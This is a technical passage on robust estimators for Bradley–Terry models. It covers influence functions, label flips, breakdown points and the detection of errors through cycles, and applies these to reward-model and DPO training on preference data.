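# Trimmed Likelihood and Divergence-Based Robust Estimators for Bradley–Terry Models

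## The Bradley–Terry model and the measures of robustness

The Bradley–Terry model turns the results of pairwise comparisons into scores. A comparison may be a chess game, a tasting of two wines or a person's choice between two answers from a chatbot. Each item gets one score, and the difference between two items' scores determines the probability that one beats the other. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the model in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists later uses, from journal citations and animal behaviour to the development of large language models.

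Analysts usually compute the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded results most probable. Some records are wrong, for example because a judge misread the question, a labeler clicked the wrong button, or a player lost on purpose. Robust estimators limit how far such records can move the scores. Bounded-influence M-estimators cap the effect of any one comparison. Trimmed likelihood leaves out the comparisons that fit worst, and estimators built on the density power divergence or the gamma-divergence give less weight to results that have low probability under the fitted model. Robust estimators are usually somewhat less precise than maximum likelihood when the data are clean.

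### Scores, wins and the likelihood

Write $s_i$ for the score of item $i$. The model is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(s_i-s_j))}=\sigma(s_i-s_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The difference $s_i-s_j$ is the margin. A margin of 0 gives even chances, a margin of 2 gives the stronger item an 88% chance, and a margin of 4 gives it 98%. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so only differences between scores carry meaning. Analysts fix the remaining freedom by convention. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, names the two usual choices: the scores sum to zero, or one reference item has the score zero.

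Suppose that item $i$ beat item $j$ in $w_{ij}$ of their $n_{ij}$ comparisons, and that the comparisons are independent. The log-likelihood is then

$$\ell(s)=\sum_{i<j}\big[w_{ij}\log\sigma(s_i-s_j)+w_{ji}\log\sigma(s_j-s_i)\big].$$

Each comparison contributes one term, $\log\sigma(m)$, to the log-likelihood, where the signed margin $m$ is the winner's score minus the loser's. An upset is a win for the item with the lower score, so it has a negative signed margin and a low log-likelihood.

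To find the maximum, differentiate with respect to one score. The slope of $\log\sigma(m)$ is $1-\sigma(m)$. A win over $j$ therefore pushes $s_i$ up with force $1-\sigma(s_i-s_j)$, and a loss to $j$ pushes it down with force $\sigma(s_i-s_j)$. At the maximum the pushes cancel, which gives one equation for each item:

$$\sum_j w_{ij}=\sum_j n_{ij}\,\sigma(s_i-s_j).$$

The left side is the number of comparisons that item $i$ won, and the right side is its expected number of wins under the model. Maximum likelihood thus sets every item's expected wins equal to its observed wins.

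Once the schedule of comparisons is fixed, these equations depend on the results only through the win totals. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth illustrate this with a data set containing a cycle, in which $k$ beat $l$, $l$ beat $m$ and $m$ beat $k$. Reversing all three results leaves every item's win total unchanged, so the scores stay the same.

The equations do not always have a finite solution. If an item never loses, its expected wins fall short of its observed wins at any finite score, so its estimate goes to infinity. Data patterns of this kind are called separation. Finite and unique estimates exist if and only if, for every split of the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other. Lester Ford proved this condition in 1957, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives it. A penalty on large scores guarantees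 finite estimates whatever the results.

The model is a logistic regression in disguise. Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome by setting its log-odds equal to a weighted sum of covariates. For a comparison of $i$ with $j$, let the covariate vector $x_{ij}$ have $+1$ in position $i$, $-1$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Then

$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)}=x_{ij}^{\top}s=s_i-s_j,$$

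and the scores are the regression coefficients, with no intercept. With three items, a comparison of A with B has the covariate vector $(1,-1,0)$. This matters for what follows because statisticians developed most of the robust theory for logistic regression, and a result stated there carries over when its assumptions hold for vectors of this special form. One difference works in favour of paired comparisons. In a general logistic regression, a bad observation can have a wrong outcome or a wildly wrong covariate. Here the covariates record only which two items met, so as long as that record is right, the only possible error is the name of the winner.

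### A running example with three items

Let items A, B and C have true scores 2, 0 and −2, and let each pair meet 100 times. Under the model, A beats B with probability 0.881, B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability 0.982. The clean data use the expected number of wins, rounded to whole numbers, so A beats B 88 times, B beats C 88 times and A beats C 98 times. The corrupted data reverse the recorded winner in 20 of A's victories over C, which leaves A with 78 recorded wins over C and doesn't change the counts for the other two pairs.

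Both data sets are symmetric. Exchanging A with C and reversing every result leaves the counts as they were, so the fitted step from A to B must equal the fitted step from B to C. Call it $s$. B won 12 times against A and 88 times against C, and its equation, $100(1-\sigma(s))+100\,\sigma(s)=100$, holds for every $s$. Only A's equation remains:

$$100\,\sigma(s)+100\,\sigma(2s)=\text{wins of A}.$$

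On the clean data A has $88+98=186$ wins, and the solution is $s\approx1.98$. On the corrupted data A has 166 wins, and the solution is $s\approx1.13$.

| Pair | Clean wins | Fitted wins, clean ($s\approx1.98$) | Corrupted wins | Fitted wins, corrupted ($s\approx1.13$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88 | 87.9 | 88 | 75.5 |
| B over C | 88 | 87.9 | 88 | 75.5 |
| A over C | 98 | 98.1 | 78 | 90.5 |

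Errors in 20 of 300 comparisons (6.7%) have cut both steps by 43%. They also distort the fit for pairs whose records are correct. A still beats B in 88 of 100 recorded comparisons, but the fitted model now predicts 75.5 wins. The likelihood equations require only that A's expected wins total 166, so the fit can be too low for this pair and too high for A's other pair.

A different set of errors would give exactly the same maximum likelihood scores. Flipping 10 wins of the stronger item in every pair of the clean data changes the counts to 78, 78 and 88. A again has 166 wins, B has 100 and C has 34, so maximum likelihood again returns 1.13. The fitted counts of 75.5, 75.5 and 90.5 are now close to the recorded ones, and nothing in the table would alert an analyst to the errors. In the first case, the fitted counts miss by 12.5 wins in each pair, though not all in the same direction, and a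 robust estimator can exploit a misfit of that size.

### The same likelihood in reward models and DPO

Developers of language models collect comparisons too. A labeler sees a prompt $x$ and two responses, and marks one as preferred, $y_w$, and the other as rejected, $y_l$. A reward model is a neural network $r_\theta(x,y)$ that gives a score to a response, and its standard training loss is the negative Bradley–Terry log-likelihood, averaged over the data set:

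$$\mathcal L_{\text{RM}}(\theta)=-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

A second training stage, reinforcement learning, adjusts the language model so that its responses earn high rewards. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this loss for OpenAI's InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the loss is still the most common choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep-learning theory, describes training a reward model as "logistic regression on reward differences".

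The data look very different from a chess league's, though. Fang and colleagues list 136,000 comparisons among 53 models for Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare the answers of anonymous language models. That is about 5,000 comparisons per model. HH-RLHF, a collection of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, has 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses, so a response typically appears only once. Fitting a separate score for each response would not work there, because every winner's score would be infinite. The network can learn from such data only because similar responses share parameters. In a reward model, the equality of observed and expected wins therefore no longer holds for each item, and robustness results that rely on many comparisons per item do not automatically apply.

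Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the language model on the preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of the reinforcement-learning stage: high reward, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a given reward $r$, the best language model has a closed form, in which the probability of a response is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives

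$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The normalizing constant $Z(x)$ is intractable, since it sums over all possible responses. It depends on the prompt alone, however, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the remaining terms into the likelihood yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(m_\theta)\big],\qquad m_\theta=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

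The signed margin $m_\theta$ is positive when the trained model favours the preferred response more strongly than the reference model does. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) still describes the DPO objective as the foundation of modern preference-alignment methods.

Both losses have the form $-\log\sigma(m)$, with the signed margin $m$ computed from rewards in one case and from log-probabilities in the other. A method that changes how $-\log\sigma(m)$ treats improbable results can therefore be used with either loss, and the robust versions of DPO are examples of such methods. Rafailov and colleagues note that the gradient of their loss gives each pair the weight $\sigma(-m)$, which is largest when the model ranks the rejected response above the preferred one. They found this weighting important because a version without it could make the language model degenerate. On a mislabeled pair, however, the weighting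 is harmful, because the wrong label gets more weight as the model learns the true preference.

### Contamination, flips and upsets

Robust statistics describes bad data with a mixture. A share $1-\varepsilon$ of the observations comes from the model's distribution $F$, and a share $\varepsilon$ comes from some other distribution $G$, about which the theory assumes nothing:

$$F_\varepsilon=(1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon G.$$

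The contamination rate is $\varepsilon$. A contaminated comparison can still have the right winner. If a labeler who picks winners by coin toss supplies a tenth of the data, the contamination rate is 10%, but about half of that labeler's choices match those a careful labeler would have made.

The term "flip" is narrower and means a comparison whose recorded winner is the true loser. When flips occur at random with rate $\varepsilon$, the recorded win probability becomes $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m)+\varepsilon(1-\sigma(m))$. For A against C, with a true margin of 4, a flip rate of 10% lowers this probability from 0.982 to 0.886. Without flips, a margin of 2.05 would give the same probability, so the flips make the margin look about half its true size. For preference data, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 5% to 20% as the range that covers most real annotation noise.

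Upsets are much more common than flips because the model itself produces them. The clean data in the running example contain 26 upsets in 300 comparisons and no flips. A simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley–Terry model, again with no recording errors. In 33.6% of them, the winner was not the item with the higher noiseless score.

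Disagreement between labelers also does not distinguish labeling mistakes from the random variation that the Bradley–Terry model already includes. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. If nobody makes mistakes and every pair of responses has the same margin, two independent labelers agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability that a labeler chooses the response with the higher score. Agreement of 72.6% then implies $p\approx0.84$, or a margin of 1.63. But the predicted agreement is the same if one response is always plainly better and each labeler independently picks the wrong one with probability of about 0.16. The first case requires no correction, while in the second about one label in six is wrong. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, and the agreement rate alone is not enough to determine where.

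### How statisticians measure robustness

Most of the estimators in this field are M-estimators, a class that Peter Huber introduced in 1964. An M-estimator minimizes the sum of a loss $\rho$ over the observations. When $\rho$ is smooth and convex, this is equivalent to setting the sum of its derivatives $\psi$ to zero. Maximum likelihood is the case where $\rho$ is the negative log-likelihood.

The influence function measures what a very small amount of contamination does. Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors*, give the standard definition. Let $T(F)$ be the estimate that a method returns when the data have distribution $F$, and let $\delta_x$ be a distribution that puts all its mass on one kind of observation, $x$. Then

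$$\mathrm{IF}(x;T,F)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0^+}\frac{T((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon\,\delta_x)-T(F)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a single pair, A and B, maximum likelihood estimates the margin as the log-odds of A's win rate. If the true margin is 2, differentiation gives an influence of $-(1+e^2)\approx-8.4$ for a win by B. Contaminating the data with 1% of extra B wins should lower the estimated margin by about 0.084, and the exact decrease is 0.081. For M-estimators, the influence function is proportional to $\psi$, so it is bounded if $\psi$ is bounded.

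Some losses do more than bound an observation's pull. An estimator or loss is redescending if the pull falls back to zero as the observation becomes less probable under the model. The loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ is not redescending, because its pull, $1-\sigma(m)$, rises from 0.88 at a signed margin of −2 to 0.98 at −4 and practically 1 at −10. The loss $1-\sigma(m)$ is redescending. Minimizing it maximizes the average probability of the recorded results instead of their average log-probability. Its pull, $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, peaks at 0.25 for an even match and falls to 0.105 at −2, 0.018 at −4 and less than 0.0001 at −10, so an extreme upset has almost no effect.

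However, the estimator that loss gives is not Fisher consistent, meaning that it does not recover the true scores even when the model holds and the data are unlimited. For an M-estimator, Fisher consistency requires $\psi$ to average to zero at the true parameter (*On the adversarial robustness of robust estimators*, 2018). Suppose A beats B with probability 0.88. The average probability of the results is then $0.88\,\sigma(m)+0.12\,(1-\sigma(m))=0.12+0.76\,\sigma(m)$, which keeps rising as $m$ grows, so the estimated margin is infinite even with unlimited data from the model. Huber corrects this by subtracting from $\psi$ its expected value under the model. The equation for this pair then has its solution at $\sigma(m)=0.88$, and the pull still fades for extreme upsets.

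The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad observations that can make an estimate useless. Frank Hampel introduced it in 1968, and David Donoho and Huber adapted it to finite samples in 1983. When outcomes are only wins and losses, "useless" can reasonably be defined in more than one way.

The efficiency of a robust estimator is the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate divided by the variance of the robust estimate, with both computed on clean data. An efficiency of 80% means that the robust method needs 125 comparisons to reach the precision that maximum likelihood reaches with 100. In large samples, the variance of an M-estimator is the average squared influence divided by the number of observations, so the influence function determines the loss of precision as well as the robustness.

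Ignoring every comparison of A with C in the running example is a crude robust method that illustrates the definition. Each step then depends on only one pair, and both steps are estimated as the log-odds of 88 wins in 100, which is 1.99. The 20 flips no longer matter because they are all in the discarded pair. On clean data, the estimated margin between A and C has a variance of about 0.143 with all 300 comparisons and about 0.190 with the remaining 200, so the efficiency is 75%. An analyst could choose this method only by knowing in advance which pair contained the errors. If the flips had been in the results between A and B, discarding the A–C comparisons would have removed sound data and left the errors in place.

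## What one wrong comparison does, and when it can be recognised

An analyst who doesn't know which records are wrong can only use the results to identify them. A robust estimator can therefore help only if wrong records fit the model visibly badly, and it is worth using only if those records would otherwise change the scores appreciably. Both conditions depend largely on the comparison graph, in which each item is a point and a line joins any two items that have been compared.

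### How far one comparison moves the scores

Number the comparisons $k=1,\dots,N$. Let $x_k$ be the covariate vector of comparison $k$, let $y_k$ be 1 if the first-named item won and 0 if it lost, and let $p_k=\sigma(x_k^\top s)$ be the fitted probability of a win. The likelihood equations then read $\sum_k(y_k-p_k)x_k=0$, and the difference $y_k-p_k$ is the residual. Now add one comparison with covariate vector $x$, outcome $y$ and a small weight $w$:

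$$\sum_k (y_k-p_k)\,x_k+w\,(y-p)\,x=0.$$

The scores must shift to keep the sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to $w$ at $w=0$ gives the influence of the new comparison:

$$\frac{ds}{dw}=(y-p)\,H^{+}x,\qquad H=\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)\,x_kx_k^\top .$$

Here $H$ is the information matrix, and $H^{+}$ is its inverse under the convention that scores sum to zero. Setting $w=1$ approximates the effect of adding a comparison, and $w=-1$ the effect of removing one.

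The matrix has a simple structure. Give each pair the number $c_{ij}=n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$. Off the diagonal, the entries of $H$ are $-c_{ij}$, and each diagonal entry is the sum of the $c_{ij}$ for that item. In the running example, at the true scores 2, 0 and −2, the 100 comparisons of A with B give 10.50, as do those of B with C, but the 100 comparisons of A with C give only 1.77:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}12.27&-10.50&-1.77\\-10.50&21.00&-10.50\\-1.77&-10.50&12.27\end{pmatrix}.$$

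A matrix of this form is a weighted graph Laplacian, which also describes an electrical network. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) builds its theory on this analogy. Each compared pair becomes a wire with conductance $c_{ij}$. If one unit of current enters at item $i$ and leaves at item $j$, the resulting voltages are $H^{+}x_{ij}$. A comparison of $i$ with $j therefore changes the gap between any two items by the comparison's residual times the voltage difference between those items. The voltage difference is largest between $i$ and $j$, where it equals the effective resistance $R_{ij}$.

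Between A and C, the direct wire has conductance 1.77 and the route through B has 5.25, so the total is 7.02 and the resistance is 0.143. Turning one recorded win of A over C into a loss lowers the residual by 1 and the A–C gap by about 0.143. At that rate, 20 flips would lower the gap by 2.9, but the actual fall is 1.7, from 3.96 to 2.25. The formula overstates the fall because conductance rises as margins shrink (to 8.6 for A–C at the corrupted fit), so each further flip moves the scores less.

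Han and colleagues prove that effective resistance is also the large-sample variance of the estimated gap when the design is sufficiently well connected. One flip therefore shifts the estimated gap most where that gap is least certain. The standard error of the A–C gap is 0.38, and three flips produce a bias larger than that.

Resistance is high when few comparisons link two items. Han and colleagues show that if each pair meets at most once, the graph is well connected, and every comparison has a conductance of 1, the resistance between items $i$ and $j$ is about $1/d_i+1/d_j$, where $d_i$ is the number of comparisons involving item $i$. Comparisons between evenly matched items each have a conductance of only ¼, so the resistance is four times as large. One flip then moves the gap by about 0.8 if both items have 10 comparisons, and by 0.008 if both have 1,000.

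Lopsided comparisons are also weak links. At a margin of 4, a comparison has about a fourteenth of the conductance of an even match. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example in which item $i$ beats $k$ with probability 0.99 and $k$ beats $j$ with probability 0.02. Two trained models reproduce the probability for $i$ over $k$ to within about 0.01, but one gives $i$ a 0.96 probability of beating $j$ and the other gives 0.50. Odds multiply along the chain, so if the probability for $k$ over $j$ stays at 0.02, a probability of 0.98 for $i$ over $k$ implies 0.50 for $i$ over $j$, 0.99 implies 0.67, and 0.999 implies 0.95.

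Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, used influence to find the votes on which a leaderboard depends. They ranked votes by their influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and refitted the scores. In a Chatbot Arena data set of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 at the top with another. In both votes the new leader had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. (Their printed formula for logistic regression has an extra factor $p(1-p)$, which the derivation above does not produce. The exact refit means that their finding does not depend on it.)

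Two votes in a data set this large can reverse only a very small gap, so the leaders were practically tied. The result does not show that the two votes were mistakes. When Huang and colleagues instead removed 1% of the votes at random, the top model stayed the same in 77% of trials. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 prepared questions, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

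### Items and features

For a fixed set of items with fixed true scores, the influence of one comparison is bounded, because the residual lies between −1 and 1, the covariate vector contains only +1, −1 and zeros, and there are finitely many pairs. The bound can still be large. For a single pair, the influence of an upset is −8.4 at a margin of 2, −56 at 4 and −404 at 6.

No such bound exists when scores depend on features (numbers that describe an item), as in reward models. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the covariate vector is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, whose entries can have any size. Take a single feature with coefficient 1, and let the losing response exceed the winner by $x$ on that feature. The upset pulls the coefficient down by contributing $-x\,\sigma(x)$ to the gradient of the log-likelihood. The size of this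 contribution is 0.73 at $x=1$, 2.9 at $x=3$ and 10.0 at $x=10$. Capping the features would bound it.

*Robust Inference with Binary Data* (Victoria-Feser, 2002) simulated misclassified outcomes and extreme covariates in logistic regression, with up to 100 observations and two normally distributed covariates. With one set of true coefficients, reversing 1% of the outcomes biased maximum likelihood, while with another set the estimates stayed almost unbiased with up to 5% reversed. Replacing a single covariate value with 10 could bias all three coefficients. Unlike a set of comparisons between fixed items, a reward model is open to both misclassified outcomes and extreme covariates, and capping residuals alone does not control the influence of extreme features.

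### When errors leave a misfit

Suppose first that only A and B meet, and that A wins 88% of a very large number of comparisons. A margin of 1.99 with no flips gives this win rate, as does a margin of 2.47 with 5% random flips or 3.66 with 10%. Every flip rate from zero to just under 12% has a margin that gives the recorded results exactly the same likelihood, so more data for this pair cannot separate the flip rate from the margin.

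A flip rate of 90% with a margin of −3.66 fits equally well. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the same symmetry for whole data sets. Reversing every preference in the model while swapping which labels are treated as trusted and which as flipped leaves the likelihood unchanged. Choosing between the two fits requires assuming that most labels are right.

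More items do not help detect a wrong comparison if the comparison graph is a tree, that is, a connected graph without cycles. Starting from any item, we can set the scores one line of the graph at a time so that each margin equals the log-odds of the recorded win rate, which gives a perfect fit for any win rates strictly between 0 and 1. If we remove the A–C comparisons from the running example and flip 20 of A's 88 wins over B, A has 68 wins and the fitted margin falls from 1.99 to 0.75, but no misfit appears. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove that on a tree their misfit statistic for numerical outcomes, such as point differences, is always zero. The log-odds argument gives the corresponding result for wins and losses.

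A cycle adds a condition that the win rates can violate. In the triangle, the log-odds for A over B and for B over C must add up to the log-odds for A over C, apart from chance variation. In the clean data the discrepancy is 0.09, about a tenth of a standard error. It rises to 2.72, or 5.5 standard errors, with 20 flips between A and C. With 10 flips in every pair it is only 0.54, or 1.2 standard errors, which no sensible test would flag.

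The discrepancy does not identify the faulty pair. Changing 20 A–C records would remove it, but so would changing about 55 records for A–B alone or B–C alone. Choosing A–C as the faulty pair therefore means assuming that errors are rare. Larger graphs provide more evidence. The number of independent cycles is the number of compared pairs, minus the number of items, plus one. This is 1 for the triangle and 1,326 for a league of 53 items in which every pair meets.

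A pair's leverage, $c_{ij}R_{ij}$, is the share of a small error in its recorded log-odds that its own fitted margin absorbs. The rest remains as misfit. When the comparison graph is a tree, every leverage is 1, so none of the error shows as misfit. In the running example, leverage is 0.25 for A–C but 0.87 for A–B, so an error between A and B is much harder to see. Leverages add up to the number of items minus one, so the average in the full league of 53 is only 0.04. An error confined to one pair there would be almost entirely visible.

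*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) turned this reasoning into a general decomposition, which splits pairwise differences into a part that some set of scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that no scores can reproduce. In *Robust Statistical Ranking*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014) look for wrong comparisons in the cyclic part. They simulated 1,000 comparisons among 16 items and reversed some of them at random. The probability that their method ranked a reversed comparison as more suspicious than a correct one was 0.98 with 30% of the comparisons reversed, 0.90 with 40%, and 0.50, the same as chance, with half. These figures are too optimistic for Bradley–Terry data. In the simulation, the better item won every comparison before the reversals, so there were no genuine upsets to confuse with errors.

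Cycles can also be real. A team may reliably beat a stronger rival because its style of play works well against that opponent, and Singh and Davidov report persistent cyclical structure among NBA teams. A large discrepancy is evidence that either the model or the records are wrong, and further knowledge is needed to tell which.

Some errors satisfy every cycle condition. Suppose A beats B in 88 of 100 comparisons, B beats C in 88 of 100, and A beats C in 98 of 100. Flipping 38 of B's wins over C and 10 of A's wins over C leaves B and C with 50 wins each against each other, and A with 88 wins against each of them. The Bradley–Terry model fits these counts perfectly, giving B and C equal scores. The same is true of any flips that amount to adding a bonus to an item's score, so systematic favouritism can go undetected by every test based on misfit.

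In preference data for language models, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so the graph consists of separate pairs and has no cycles. Evidence of error can then come only from shared features. Suppose the reward is proportional to one feature, and responses with an advantage of 1 on it win 75% of the time. Responses with an advantage of 2 should then win 90% of the time. If the records show 80%, either 12.5% of those labels are flipped or the reward isn't proportional to the feature. A more flexible reward function would fit both rates without any flips. Luo and colleagues point out that flips which depend on the features, the counterpart of favouritism here, can pull the fit in a wrong direction even when they are a minority.

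### Random flips compress the scores

If each record flips with the same probability $\varepsilon<\tfrac12$, whatever the items, the win probability moves towards one half and the apparent margin becomes

$$m'=\log\frac{\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)}{1-\varepsilon-(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)}.$$

With a flip rate of 10%:

| True margin | Recorded win probability | Apparent margin | Ratio |
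|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.685 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.805 | 1.42 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.886 | 2.05 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.898 | 2.18 | 0.36 |

Small margins are multiplied by about $1-2\varepsilon$, here 0.8. Large ones shrink to at most $\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, here 2.20. In the running example, maximum likelihood would estimate both steps as 1.21 instead of 2.

Because the compression is uneven, the apparent margins in a cycle do not add up. The two apparent steps from A to C are 1.42 each and sum to 2.83, but the apparent A–C margin is 2.05. Detecting that difference at three standard errors would take about 330 comparisons per pair. Even then, a win probability that levels off for reasons unrelated to recording errors would produce the same kind of difference.

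For reward models that are linear in their features, Luo and colleagues explain when compression is harmless to the ranking. If flips are independent of the features, and the feature differences are spread symmetrically in all directions, then with unlimited data the fit shrinks in scale but keeps its direction. Without that symmetry, the ranking can change. Suppose A beats O with a true margin of 4, B beats P with a margin of 2, P beats O with a margin of 1.5, and no other pairs meet. B is then 3.5 above O, so A ranks above B. With 10% uniform random flips, A appears to be 2.05 above O and B appears to be $1.42+1.12=2.54$ above it, which reverses the order of A and B.

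The lost scale also matters when the scores serve as rewards, because the formula for the best language model depends on the reward only through $r/\beta$. Halving every reward therefore has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

### The limit for a single label

Even perfect knowledge of the scores leaves doubt about individual records. Luo and colleagues establish the limit as part of the theory for a method that weights comparisons by estimated reliability. Let the true margin $d$ be known, and suppose that a label is equally likely to be intact or flipped. An intact label favours the stronger item with probability $\sigma(|d|)$, and a flipped one does so with probability $1-\sigma(|d|)$. The best rule is to call a label flipped exactly when it is an upset, and its probability of error is

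$$e=\frac{1}{1+\exp(|d|)}.$$

Equal priors are convenient but unrealistic. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an upset comes from a flipped label as $e^{|d|}\,\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. The last column of the table uses $\varepsilon=10\%$.

| True margin | Error per label, equal priors | Expected errors in 1,000 labels | Probability that an upset is a flip, 10% flips |
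|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 269 | 23% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 47 | 69% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 2.5 | 98% |

At a margin of 1, most upsets are genuine, and reversing them all would introduce more errors than the data contained. An upset is more likely to be a flip than a genuine result only when the margin exceeds 2.2. If flips are independent, more labels for the same pair do not change these figures, because they add information only about the margin, which the calculation already takes as known.

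Finding every flip in a large data set is harder still. With $n$ labels at a common margin, the probability of judging all of them correctly is $(1-e)^n$, which is 8% for 1,000 labels at a margin of 6. The expected number of errors is about $n\exp(-|d|)$, which falls below one only when the margin exceeds $\log n$. Luo and colleagues prove that the probability of recovering all flips tends to one if every margin is at least $(1+\epsilon)\log n$ for some $\epsilon>0$. They also prove that, under equal priors, this probability tends to zero for every method if a fixed share of the margins stays bounded.

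For the 160,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF, $\log n$ is 12, and a margin that large means a win probability of 99.9994%. The agreement rate among InstructGPT's labelers implied a typical margin of 1.63 if nobody made mistakes. The flips in such data therefore can't all be identified, and a realistic aim is to limit the effect of those at large margins.

Flips that are harder to detect can do just as much harm. A flip changes the residual by 1 whatever the margin, so its effect on the maximum likelihood scores depends only on the network. In the running example with a flip rate of 10%, an upset between A and C has an 86% probability of being a flip, compared with 45% for an upset between A and B. Yet at the true scores, a flip between A and B lowers the A–B gap by 0.083, slightly more than the 0.071 from a flip between A and C.

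## What breakdown means when outcomes are wins and losses

An estimator's breakdown point depends on what counts as a useless estimate. For numerical data, an estimate usually counts as useless if bad data can push it arbitrarily far. Replacing a single observation can do this to a mean, while a median withstands the replacement of almost half the sample.

With wins and losses, this definition gives answers that have little to do with robustness. In the clean data of the running example, A lost 12 times to B and twice to C. Reversing those 14 of the 300 results leaves A undefeated, so its maximum-likelihood score is infinite and the estimate has formally broken down, even though the order A, B, C is still right. In the corrupted data, 20 of A's wins over C are recorded as losses. Making A undefeated then takes 34 reversals, so by this definition the estimator is more robust on the corrupted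 data than on the clean data.

The count also doesn't help in choosing a method. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, cite a result that Andreas Christmann proved in 1994 that in logistic regression, the number of replacements needed to send an estimate to infinity is the same for every sensible estimator, robust or not. Less sensible estimators can have higher breakdown points. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, point out that an estimator that always returns zero has a breakdown point of 1. In ordinary regression, the requirement that estimates shift along with the data excludes such estimators, but the symmetries of logistic regression do not. They also describe a less absurd case, a squared-error fit with a small penalty on large predictions, which has a breakdown point of $1-k/n$ with $k$ covariates and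 $n$ observations in general position.

A useful definition of breakdown therefore has to specify the kind of failure. The scores can explode, with at least one gap between items becoming infinite. They can also collapse, so that all items come out equal, or reverse the order of the items. It also matters whether bad results replace good ones or are added to them, because replacement can remove the upsets that keep a score finite.

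The table gives the smallest number of bad results needed to produce each failure of maximum likelihood on the clean data. All pairs meet equally often, and reversing results does not change this, so maximum likelihood still ranks the items by total wins, which start at 186, 100 and 14. Adding a result changes the difference between an item's wins and half its comparisons by only half as much as reversing one does, so it takes about twice as many additions as reversals.

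| Failure | Results reversed, out of 300 | Results added to the 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite score | 14 | impossible |
| B ranks above A | 44 | 87 |
| All scores equal | 86 | 172 |
| Order fully reversed | 87 | 173 |

### Added outliers and the collapse of the slopes

Croux and colleagues proved the result marked "impossible" in the table. If the maximum-likelihood estimate is finite on the original data, then for any number $m$ of added observations there is a bound that the new estimate cannot exceed, whatever those observations are. An influential 1989 paper had claimed the opposite.

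Suppose $m$ results are added to $N$ original results among $t$ items. Equal scores give a loss of $\log 2$ per result, so the total loss at the maximum-likelihood scores is at most $(N+m)\log 2$. A win by an item whose score is $g$ below the loser's adds at least $g$ to the loss, so no recorded winner can lie more than $(N+m)\log 2$ below the item it beat. If the original scores were finite, a chain of at most $t-1$ original wins leads from any item to any other, so no gap can exceed $(t-1)(N+m)\log 2$. The gaps actually grow far more slowly than this bound. If A leads B by 88 wins to 12, adding 10,000 more wins for A raises the margin only from 1.99 to 6.73.

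Croux and colleagues proved that adding two well-placed outliers per covariate to a logistic regression can bring all the slopes arbitrarily close to zero, however large the original sample size $n$. With $q$ covariates, the breakdown point of maximum likelihood is therefore at most $2q/(n+2q)$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows.

A reward that depends on one feature shows why. Let $b$ be the coefficient, and add two comparisons in which the responses differ by $x$ on the feature, one won by the response with more of it and one by the response with less. Whatever the sign of $b$, one of the two results contradicts it and costs at least $|b|x$. The total loss cannot exceed $(n+2)\log 2$, so

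$$|b|\le\frac{(n+2)\log 2}{x}.$$

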